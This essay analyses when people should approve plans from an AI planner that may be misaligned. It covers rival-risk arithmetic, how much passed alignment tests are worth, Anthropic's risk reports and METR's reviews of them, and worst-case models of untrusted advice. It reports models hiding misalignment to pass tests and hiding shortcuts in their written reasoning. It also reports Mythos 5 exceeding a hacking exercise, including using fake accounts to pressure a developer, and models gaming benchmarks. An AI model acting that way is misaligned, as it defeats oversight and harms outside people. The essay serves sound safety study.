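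Comparing action risk with inaction risk makes sense only if people will face just one of them. If the approvers act and the rival acts anyway, people face both. Suppose the approvers' plan has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 40% chance. The chance of getting through both safely is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so acting raises the total risk from 40% to 52%, even though the approvers' plan is half as risky as the rival's.

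Most real plans would fall between these extremes and have some chance of stopping the rival. Let a be the risk from the approvers' own plan, b the risk from the rival's, and c the probability that acting stops the rival, who would otherwise be certain to act. If the approvers refuse, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − b. If they act, their own plan has to go safely, which has probability 1 − a. Then the rival, which is still free to act with probability 1 − c, must not cause a catastrophe either. Acting is safer when

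(1 − a)(1 − (1 − c)b) > 1 − b

which rearranges to

a < cb / (1 − (1 − c)b)

If the rival's risk is 40% and the plan is certain to stop it, the approvers can accept any risk of their own below 40%, as in the simple version of the argument. If the plan has a 50% chance of stopping the rival, the limit falls to 25%, and if the chance is 10%, it falls to about 6%. The formula treats the two risks as independent, which is only approximately right if both planners share the same flaws, but it still shows how quickly the case for acting weakens as the plan becomes less likely to stop the rival.

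The problem gets worse with more rivals. Suppose there are five, as Yudkowsky expects, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they pose a 41% risk. Acting on a plan that has a 30% risk of its own and stops only one rival raises the total to 54%, though approvers might think it an improvement because 30% is less than 41%. A plan that stops one rival reduces the total risk only if its own risk is below the 10% that rival poses.

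The earlier break-even probabilities also depend on the plan's chance of stopping the rival, because even an aligned planner's plan is worth less than 1 if a rival may still ruin the result. In the table, w = 0.95 and s = 0.2, as before.

| Chance that a rival acts if the approvers refuse | Plan certain to stop it | Plan has a 50% chance of stopping it | Plan can't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
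| 50% | 57.5% | 71.9% | 95.8% |
| 90% | 27.5% | 43.0% | 98.2% |

In the last column, the required confidence rises as the rival becomes more active. If the rival acts, its planner decides the outcome whether or not the approvers had a good plan, so their plan can help only if the rival stays out. A misaligned planner could still do all its damage, even where the rival's planner would have turned out well. The relative-risk argument therefore supports a plan to cure cancer or make money only if the plan also changes what rivals do, and a company that cites its competitors to justify a plan that doesn't has left out c.

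Yudkowsky believes that any plan that stopped rivals would have to be extremely powerful. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power is required. He thinks there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning actions weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop the next developer from destroying the world. If he is right, a and c rise together, because the plans most likely to stop a rival are also the most dangerous if the planner is misaligned. They are also among the hardest for people to check.

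Karnofsky sees gentler ways to reduce the risk from rivals. Safe AI systems could find and fix security holes before misaligned ones exploit them, help governments detect dangerous projects, or speed up alignment research that a company could share with its competitors. Redwood Research also suggests publishing and promoting alignment methods. These measures mostly make a rival's planner safer or limit the damage it can do, without stopping the rival. They may not be enough against a reckless developer with a very capable system. But people can check many of these measures, for example by testing a security fix before installing it, so using them often doesn't require approving an unverifiable plan.

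### Are approving and refusing the only choices?

R should be the value of the best alternative to the plan, which is rarely doing nothing. Karnofsky's suggestions for Magma include merging with a competitor, sharing safety methods, demonstrating the danger to other developers, and helping an international agency monitor AI projects. Suppose the plan is certain to stop the rival, but a public warning would cut the chance of the rival acting from 90% to 50%. The option of giving that warning raises the break-even probability from 27.5% to 57.5%, so approvers who are 50% confident in their planner should now refuse the plan. If they could instead share enough safety research to raise the chance that the rival's AI is aligned from 20% to 60%, the break-even probability would be 63.5%.

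*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. It argues that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. This counts against any version of the argument that treats today's risks of acting and not acting as fixed. Approvers can spend time lowering the risk of acting, and they can sometimes lower the risk of not acting as well.

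Whether refusing would help depends partly on how other people react. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would see no good reason to pause if there was a strong enough case that an AI system was not trying to take over. If the system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. Between those cases, he would want to know what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and other companies that the danger was real, or they might laugh at it and carry on. In early 2026 he expected them to carry on, and thought that a company pausing alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its competitors found it easier to raise money and hire. He did not rule out a pause being right in future.

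Karnofsky's answer about concrete signs of malice does not mention rivals. The relative-risk argument implies that a company with an alarming planner should still use it if someone else's is worse, but Karnofsky says, "I don't want to be a part of this." Perhaps such clear signs would make the alignment probability so low that the argument would also favor refusing. But his reason seems to be that there are some things a developer should not do even if a competitor will.

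Anthropic's policy also does not treat competition as a reason to proceed in every case. If the company has or is about to have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar commitment if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short. But both commitments require good evidence about projects that competitors keep secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether they apply.

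Yudkowsky would reply that most of these options only gain time. That may be true, but the relative-risk argument is strongest when no time is left. Approvers who still have a few months have options that a comparison between the risks of acting and not acting leaves out.

### Who makes the estimates?

The people estimating these probabilities are usually the ones who want to go ahead. Karnofsky warns that a developer may "naturally be biased" towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. He recommends a high bar for accepting the argument that a developer should deliberately take a catastrophic risk because others would take a bigger one.

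Small biases can add up to a large error. Suppose there is really a 50% chance that the rival acts, a 50% chance that its planner is aligned, and a 50% chance that the plan would stop the rival. With w = 0.95, the break-even probability is 83%. Now suppose the approvers bias each estimate by 20 points in favour of acting. They put the chance that the rival acts at 70%, the chance that its planner is aligned at 30%, and the chance that their plan would stop it at 70%. Their break-even probability is then 58%. If they are 70% confident in their own planner, they would go ahead when they should have refused, even though none of their estimates would look absurd to a colleague. This example assumes that their 70% confidence is itself unbiased.

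Karnofsky's large financial stake in Anthropic, which his wife co-founded and leads as president, makes the bias worse. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody could see him as independent wherever he worked. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that people could write at such length about the policy change without mentioning conflicts of interest. The conflict doesn't make his argument wrong, and outsiders can judge for themselves whether competitors seem likely to slow down. They are much less able to judge whether Anthropic's unreleased models are safer than everyone else's, so they have most reason to want a second opinion on that question.

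Under Anthropic's rules, if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the company thinks the absolute risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on such an analysis, it has to explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's.

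These rules are useful because they make Anthropic write down its assumptions so that others can challenge them. But the board and the trust will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff for information. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Even then, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, but does not commit to waiting for their comments before the board and the trust decide.

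## How well can anyone estimate the probability that a planner is aligned?

Nobody can observe a planner's aims directly, so approvers have to infer them, today mostly from tests. Developers put a model in situations where a misaligned one might misbehave, and they record how often it misbehaves. A pass may be strong evidence of alignment or almost none, depending on how often misaligned planners also pass.

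### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much. Let p₀ be the alignment probability before the test, t the chance that an aligned planner passes, and u the chance that a misaligned one passes. After a pass, the alignment probability is

p₀t / (p₀t + (1 − p₀)u)

The numerator is the probability that the planner is aligned and passes. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the planner is misaligned but still passes.

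Suppose the approvers start out 70% confident that a planner is aligned, and an aligned planner passes their tests 95% of the time. Out of 100 such planners, 70 are aligned and 66.5 of those pass, on average. If a misaligned planner passes only 10% of the time, 3 of the other 30 also pass, so a planner that passes has a 66.5 in 69.5 chance of being aligned, or about 96%. But if a misaligned planner hides its aims and passes 90% of the time, 27 of the 30 pass, and the chance is 66.5 in 93.5, or about 71%. In the second case, the approvers learn almost nothing from seeing the same good behaviour.

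More tests help only if each one could catch a misaligned planner that passed the others. If ten tests like the second were independent, passing all ten would raise the probability that the planner is aligned to 80%. But a misaligned planner that passes one test because it detects that it is being tested will probably pass the other nine for the same reason, and in that case ten passes are little more evidence of alignment than one.

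Approvers usually won't know which kind of misaligned planner they might have. Suppose they think half of misaligned planners hide their misalignment and half don't. Passing one test then raises the probability of alignment from 70% to 82%, and about nine-tenths of the remaining doubt is about planners that hide, because testing first rules out those that don't. If aligned and hiding planners always passed, no number of tests could raise the probability above 82%. To reach 99%, approvers would have to start with less than a 0.7% chance that the planner was misaligned and hiding, and the tests can't justify that belief.

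We can use the same arithmetic to calculate the standard a test has to meet. The table again uses an assumed starting probability of 70% and an assumed 95% chance that an aligned planner passes.

| Break-even probability | Highest pass rate for misaligned planners at which one pass is enough |
|---|---|
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 12% |
| 99% | 2.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

Researchers can estimate the pass rate by deliberately training some models to be misaligned and counting how many pass the tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.2%, they would need to test more than 130 such models and catch every one. Even then, the result applies to a real misaligned planner only if that planner resembles the models they trained, which it might not if it is more capable than all of them.

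A test is informative when aligned and misaligned planners would behave differently in it. This is more likely when the planner can't tell the test from real work and when developers haven't trained it on the test or anything similar. Other evidence also helps, such as interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), questioning the planner, or methods borrowed from vetting people for sensitive jobs. These methods are most useful when a planner that fooled the tests would still have trouble fooling them.

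All these figures are estimates of the probability that the planner is aligned, made before seeing the plan. The plan is in principle further evidence, but if approvers can't verify it, they may find a misaligned planner's plan as good as an aligned planner's. In that case, reading the plan will barely change the probability.

### Anthropic's case and METR's review of it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer combines such evidence. It covers the company's models up to mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5, and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the rating had been "very low" in February. In the summer of 2025, it was "very low, but not fully negligible", according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

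One of Anthropic's main claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four arguments, and judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them, its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. Based on the other two, its experience with adversarially designed training and the details of how it trained these particular models, it judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

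Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss a problem 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 1% of the time. But if the same kind of hidden misalignment gets past both, the figure stays near 10%. Anthropic's good experience with earlier models presumably depends a lot on tests like the ones it gave the current models, so at least those two arguments are not fully independent. The company also lists as a limitation of its case that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

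METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and calls the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

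Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

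An approver could easily misread this as a finding that Anthropic's models are probably aligned. In the break-even formula, limited capability affects M, the value of acting on a misaligned planner's plan. If a misaligned model can't do much damage, M isn't very low, and people can use the model without knowing much about its aims. The reviewers' doubts are about p, the probability that the model is aligned. Those doubts could be right, and limited capability may still be enough to justify using today's models.

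It would not be enough for a planner more capable than its approvers, since greater competence tends to lower M. The alignment probability then has to justify the decision on its own, because the approvers can no longer rely on the planner being weak.

Evidence that models lack dangerous abilities may already be getting weaker. METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated R&D, the danger that AI systems take over research and speed it up too far for people to manage. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. A staff survey, for example, had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do the research. Six months later, in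 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Tests have also become less useful for showing what models can't do. According to ai.rud.is, models now score too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability for the results to show much.

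Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's argument that misalignment is unlikely to spread from one running copy of a model to others. Anthropic bases this argument partly on the model's limited ability to make long-term plans and carry them out unnoticed. Redwood largely agrees, but expects that barrier to disappear soon. It also rejects the absence of such spread in earlier models as reassurance, because the new model's greater capability is what would make the spread possible.

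The same essay warns that a model can have mostly good motives when developers test it and develop bad ones later, in use, a problem that better tests before release wouldn't solve. For instance, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period. Redwood Research suggests that a model might turn to ambitious goals of its own only occasionally, when someone gives it a particularly ambitious real-world task. Making a large plan that nobody can check is that kind of task. So approvers need to know how likely the planner is to be aligned while working on this plan, which is slightly different from what a test on smaller jobs three months earlier estimates.

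### How training can spoil the evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. An accident Google described in October shows how easily this evidence can become unreliable. During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

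If we treat the two percentages as the chance that a shortcut goes unmentioned, we can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a reader should trust reasoning that mentions none. Before the accident, a reader who started out 70% sure that the model took no shortcut on some task would have become about 95% sure after finding no mention of one. After the accident, the same reader should become only 87% sure, even though the reasoning looks cleaner.

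The accident involved shortcuts on training tasks, which are very different from a hidden plan to harm people. Training favoured reasoning that did not mention the shortcuts, and this could have happened without any intent to deceive. That makes the finding more worrying for approvers in one respect, because a planner's stated reasoning can become a poor guide to what it does even if the planner has no bad aims. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

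Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Disclosures like these show approvers which evidence to discount. A developer that had made the same mistake without noticing would in good faith present its model's clean reasoning as evidence.

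Alignment benchmarks, the standard sets of test cases that companies report results on, have the same weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game them. If it has, u is high, and a rise in scores over the years may reflect only a rise in u.

### Is alignment improving?

The best recent evidence of improvement came from an incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI asked Mythos 5 to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, in ways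 that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic and the institute then investigated further and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

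One side thinks the newer models are more likely to be aligned, and the other thinks a misaligned model has become more likely to pass. Both views are probably partly right, but they predict the same test results, so more runs of the same test would not separate them.

Other results are encouraging. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. After discovering that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, and the search found no others as serious.

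The larger search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but in most of those transcripts a misaligned model would have had no opportunity to do anything similar, so it would have left the same clean record as an aligned one. The nine runs in 43 come from a setting where the model had the opportunity, but it had also been told to hack something and had its safeguards removed, which makes that rate unfairly high. Neither figure is a good estimate of the chance that a planner would betray people who asked it for a drug or a treaty. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic used Claude for the second stage of the larger search, so the results depended partly on one Claude model recognising another's misbehaviour.

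Most of the failures found so far have been fairly visible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents it discusses partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An overzealous model like this leaves traces. Redwood Research also thinks that consistent opposition to people is still quite unlikely in current models. This is a decent reason for optimism about the next year or so of ordinary use. It is a weaker reason for optimism about a superhuman planner, because overzealousness is the problem tests catch best, and removing it gives approvers little evidence about what other problems remain.

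### How far careful people differ

In a joint 2022 analysis, the two commentators cited earlier on Karnofsky's imaginary company Magma each estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an AI catastrophe. They considered the same scenario, including the number of months Magma had available. One gave 25%, with a range from 10% to 50%, and the other gave 56%, with a range from 42% to 78%. They also disagreed about how much extra effort would help. One thought that doubling the work on reducing AI risk would change the risk by about 3% in relative terms, and the other thought about 0.4%.

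Avoiding a catastrophe is not quite the same as having an aligned planner, but treating the two estimates as alignment probabilities shows how the disagreement would affect a decision. In the case without rivals, where the break-even probability is 95%, both commentators would refuse. At 57.5%, both would still refuse, one of them narrowly. At 27.5%, the break-even probability when a rival is 90% likely to act and the plan is certain to stop it, one would approve and the other would refuse.

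Good tests would bring the commentators' estimates closer together. Suppose the planner passes a test that 95% of aligned planners and 10% of misaligned ones pass. The estimates would rise from 25% and 56% to 76% and 92%, and passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise them to 97% and 99%. Passing the test that 90% of misaligned planners pass would raise them only to 26% and 57%. So when careful people who have seen the same results still disagree this much, the results probably weren't very informative.

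In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. These judgements are compatible if most of the danger comes from more capable models. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that his estimate appeared after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. Nobody can turn this estimate into a probability that one planner is aligned, because "above 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and it covers every developer for ten years.

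Better access to a company doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together. A planner's aims are harder to assess than the speed of research, which people can at least partly measure.

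### Can numbers like these decide anything?

Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over months. Approvers might therefore be inclined to report a range for the alignment probability instead of a single figure.

There is a reasonable case that a range adds nothing, because the expected value of approving, pA + (1 − p)M, rises in a straight line with p and so depends only on the average of p. If the approvers think p is equally likely to be 60% or 98%, approving is worth the same as if they were certain p was 79%. If the break-even probability is 85%, they should refuse in both cases.

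That is correct when the approvers have to decide today and will learn nothing more. When they can wait, a single figure for p is not enough, because the value of waiting depends on how uncertain they are about it. Take A = 1, M = 0 and R = 0.85, and suppose another month of research would reveal whether p is 60% or 98%. Half the time the approvers would learn that it is 98% and approve, for an expected value of 0.98, and half the time they would refuse and keep 0.85. The average is 0.915, so the research is worth up to 0.065 to them. If they were already certain that p was 79%, the research would be worth nothing to them.

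The average also depends on weights that nobody can defend very well. If the approvers gave the 98% figure a two-thirds chance of being right instead of a half, the average would rise to just over 85% and they would approve, even though no test result had changed. The approvers' bias towards their own planner could easily shift the weights slightly without anyone noticing.

A range is only useful if it comes from stated assumptions. Suppose some approvers start at 50% and others at 85%. They all accept that aligned planners pass a test 95% of the time, but they can't say whether misaligned ones pass it 10% or 90% of the time. After a pass, their estimates run from 51% to 98%. That range settles some decisions but not others, and the approvers can use it to work out what to investigate. If they could establish that misaligned planners pass only 10% of the time, the range would shrink to between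 90% and 98%, and the effect of their different starting points would mostly disappear. Agreeing on a starting point of 70% instead would leave a range of 71% to 96%.

Someone who opposes every plan can always widen a range until it includes the break-even probability, and the ends of the range may be as arbitrary as any single guess. The best protection against both problems is for outsiders to be able to redo the calculation. Cotra wants companies and outside evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge it. In its October assessment, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other AI developers move faster.

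## What should be done if a misaligned planner might give the worst possible advice?

The calculations so far treated M, the value of acting on a misaligned planner's plan, as known, but approvers will seldom know it. A misaligned planner might want something fairly harmless, give good advice for years, or choose the most damaging plan it can get approved. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out how people should use advice if they are unwilling to guess which of these is true.

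In their model, an adviser knows something about the world that the decision-maker doesn't. With probability α, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may say anything. The decision-maker knows α but can't tell which kind of adviser she has, so she looks for the rule that guarantees her the highest average payoff. She chooses σ, a rule for turning each message into an action, to maximise

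V(σ) = α · E(σ, truth) + (1 − α) · min E(σ, β)

The first term is her expected payoff from the rule if the adviser tells the truth. In the second, β is a strategy a misaligned adviser might use, and the minimum is her expected payoff under the strategy that hurts her most.

α is the alignment probability before the adviser has said anything, whereas p in the break-even formula is the probability after the approvers have seen the plan.

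### Believing moderate reports and capping extreme ones

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always amounts to choosing a set of reports, which they call the trust region. The decision-maker takes any report inside the region at face value. If a report falls outside, she acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the region's boundary, choosing the boundary belief whose recommended action would serve her best if the actual report were true. This limits the harm from a misaligned adviser, who does the most damage with extreme claims, but it also makes her underreact when an aligned adviser has found something extreme.

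Their main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs further tests. An AI system reads an X-ray and reports the probability that the patient is sick, and the doctor combines the report with her own evidence from an interview. Suppose sickness and health are equally likely at the outset, every report from 0% to 100% is equally likely from an aligned system, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Their formula then gives these trust regions:

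| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI system is 75% likely to be aligned, the doctor treats its report of a 99% chance of sickness as if it were 64%. If her own evidence puts the chance at 30%, combining the two gives 43%, so she doesn't order the tests. If she had taken the report at face value, she would have been 98% sure that the patient was sick. Even a system that is 99% likely to be aligned can't make her more than 92% sure without support from her own evidence.

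If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the trust region moves upwards, so the doctor believes alarming reports more readily and reassuring ones less. By the same reasoning, people who fear a harmful plan more than a missed opportunity should trust a planner's warnings more than its assurances. Doctors don't always discount AI reports this way. Dworczak and Smolin cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate.

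### How low can alignment go before advice is worthless?

If there are only two possibilities, such as sick or healthy, advice from an adviser with α at or below one half is worthless in the worst case. At exactly one half, a misaligned adviser can always lie, so each message is as likely to be false as true and the decision-maker learns nothing. If α is 40%, always lying would backfire, because the decision-maker could benefit from doing the opposite of what she was told. The misaligned adviser instead tells the truth one time in six, which brings the overall share of true messages back to one half.

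A misaligned adviser can do less damage when there are more possibilities, because a random guess is less likely to be right anyway. Suppose a pipe is leaking at one of ten equally likely places, and an engineer has time to dig at only one. An adviser who is 20% likely to be aligned names a place. If an aligned adviser always names the right place and a misaligned one never does, the engineer finds the leak 20% of the time by following the advice, compared with 10% by picking at random. The advice helps whenever α, the probability that the adviser is aligned, is above 10%.

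Dworczak and Smolin show that, in general, the minimum useful α lies between one divided by the number of possibilities and one half. It can stay at one half however many possibilities there are, as it does in one of their examples with a very symmetrical set of beliefs.

Advice therefore always helps when α is above one half, provided that any improvement in the decision-maker's information is worth something to her. This condition holds for the doctor, because her own evidence is sometimes so evenly balanced that a slight change in the AI report would change her decision. It often doesn't hold for people who can only accept or refuse, because somewhat better information may not change their choice.

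### The threshold for accepting or refusing

When the decision-maker has two options and no evidence of her own, her best rule is either to always follow the adviser or to always ignore it.

Measure everything against refusing, which then counts as zero. Let G be the expected gain from acting when acting is right, and L the expected loss from acting when it is wrong. Both are averages over every situation that might arise, so a large but rare gain adds little to G. Following a truthful adviser earns G. The worst possible adviser recommends acting in exactly the wrong situations, and following it loses L. Following the advice therefore guarantees

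αG − (1 − α)L

which is better than refusing when

α > L / (L + G)

If refusing is the better choice without any advice, L is larger than G, so this threshold is above one half. Dworczak and Smolin give the threshold as max{L, G} / (L + G), which also covers people who would act without advice. For them, G replaces L in the numerator because the worst adviser does part of its damage by talking them out of good actions. The threshold is at least one half in both cases.

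That seems to contradict the break-even probability of 27.5% for approvers whose rival was 90% likely to act. In that case, refusing was worth 0.275, a good plan 1 and a bad plan 0. Suppose that acting is right in 20% of situations. Then

G = 0.2 × (1 − 0.275) = 0.145

L = 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.22

and α has to be above 0.22/0.365, or about 60%.

### Before and after the offer

Both figures are correct, but one applies before the planner gives its advice and the other applies after it recommends acting. Suppose there are 1,000 planners, of which 603 are aligned, which is the threshold. The aligned ones recommend acting in the 20% of situations where that is right, which gives about 121 recommendations. The 397 misaligned ones recommend acting in the other 80%, which gives about 318. Of the 439 planners that recommend acting, 121 are aligned, or 27.5%.

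So the approvers need 60% confidence before they hear from the planner, which is equivalent to 27.5% after it offers a plan. Being offered a plan lowers their confidence because a misaligned planner of this kind recommends action four times as often as an aligned one. A recommendation to refuse would have raised it to 86%.

Estimates of the planner's alignment based on tests are made before anyone has seen a plan. Approvers need to update them on the planner's recommendation before comparing them with the break-even probability of 27.5%. Approvers who start out 50% confident should be only 20% confident once the planner has recommended acting, so they should refuse. If they skipped the update, they might compare 50% with 27.5% and approve the plan by mistake. The correction is larger when good opportunities are rare. If acting were right in only 5% of situations, the starting confidence required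 for approval would rise from 60% to 88%.

Reading a plan that nobody can check may reveal little about the planner, but its decision to recommend acting can reveal a lot if it was free to decline. If people demand a plan and every planner produces one, aligned and misaligned planners make offers equally often, so an offer is no evidence about whether the planner is aligned. But approvers shouldn't demand a plan just to avoid having to adjust for what an offer reveals. In the example, an aligned planner that had to produce a plan every time would produce a good one only 20% of the time. Its plans would be worth 0.2 on average, less than the 0.275 from refusing, so the approvers should turn down even a planner they knew to be aligned. They do much better with a planner that can reply that it has no good plan.

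The model also slightly understates the harm a misaligned planner can do. Dworczak and Smolin's adviser reports on a situation it did not create, so when acting is right, the worst it can do is advise against acting. A planner writes the plan itself, and a misaligned one could submit a harmful plan even when a good one was available. Following its plans would then lose 0.275 every time, which would raise the required α from 60% to about 65%. The required confidence after the offer would still be 27.5%.

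### Would a misaligned planner really do its worst?

These thresholds depend heavily on what a misaligned planner would do. The table keeps the same example and changes only that.

| What a misaligned planner does | α required before the offer |
|---|---|
| Submits a harmful plan every time | 65% |
| Recommends acting exactly when acting is wrong | 60% |
| Recommends acting in 30% of the situations where it is wrong, and never where it is right | 31% |
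| Recommends acting at random, half the time | 21% |
| Gives the same advice as an aligned planner, for now | 0% |

Approvers who assume the worst don't have to choose a row. Dworczak and Smolin say they make this assumption because the decision-maker can't rule out any output from a misaligned system. The decision-maker need not believe that the system is hostile. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), a related model of delegating medical treatment to an AI system, doesn't require the system to be malicious or deceptive either. A misaligned system would need the same information to pick out the patients whom treatment harms as an aligned one would use to pick out those who benefit.

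Economists have long used imaginary enemies like this. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) adds a "malevolent" second player to the problem of someone who doubts their own model of the world. The player doesn't have to exist, since its purpose is to show how badly a decision rule could perform. But it can choose only among models that would be hard to tell apart from the decision-maker's own using limited data. A misaligned adviser in *Robust Trust* has no such restriction.

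Approvers could also consider only the kinds of misbehaviour that their tests leave open. If they knew that a misaligned planner would recommend a bad plan in at most 30% of the situations where acting is wrong, they could lower their threshold from 60% to 31%. But it is hard to get good evidence about how misaligned planners behave when the stakes are real.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, makes the classic argument against judging options only by their worst outcomes. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, someone who follows this rule has to take the dull job, however safe flying is and however good the other job. Harsanyi adds that nobody who followed the rule could cross a street or drive over a bridge. He accepts that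 it sometimes gives sensible answers, but only where maximising expected value would give much the same ones.

Harsanyi's complaint applies less strongly to Dworczak and Smolin's objective, because it gives the worst case a weight of only 1 − α. A decision-maker who is nearly certain that her adviser is aligned will follow nearly all of its advice. But the complaint still applies to the second term, which treats the worst behaviour as certain if the planner is misaligned, even if most misaligned planners would behave like the one that recommends acting at random.

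*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay that separates several arguments people often conflate, gives one good reason to treat the two steps differently. Training isn't meant to produce a dangerous system. If some misaligned systems could get through it, the developer's risk depends on how common they are, which is an ordinary probability like α. But a misaligned planner that is trying to get past its reviewers searches for the flaw they will miss, so they can't rely on such flaws being rare.

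This kind of search can be dangerous even if the planner isn't hostile to people. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* points out that a system that generates plans to satisfy an imperfect evaluator will find bad plans that satisfy it. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful but looks better to the approvers than any good plan. A planner that considers 100 plans and submits the best-looking one has about a 10% chance of submitting a harmful one. If it considers 10,000, it is almost certain to. A planner that aims only at approval would therefore come closer to the worst case as it became more capable.

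*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* also describes a reason for pessimism that suits researchers much better than approvers. Cryptographers assume that someone intercepts every message, because a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody does. The main downside for them is some extra work, but approvers who refuse a good plan lose its benefits.

### How AI systems have gone wrong so far

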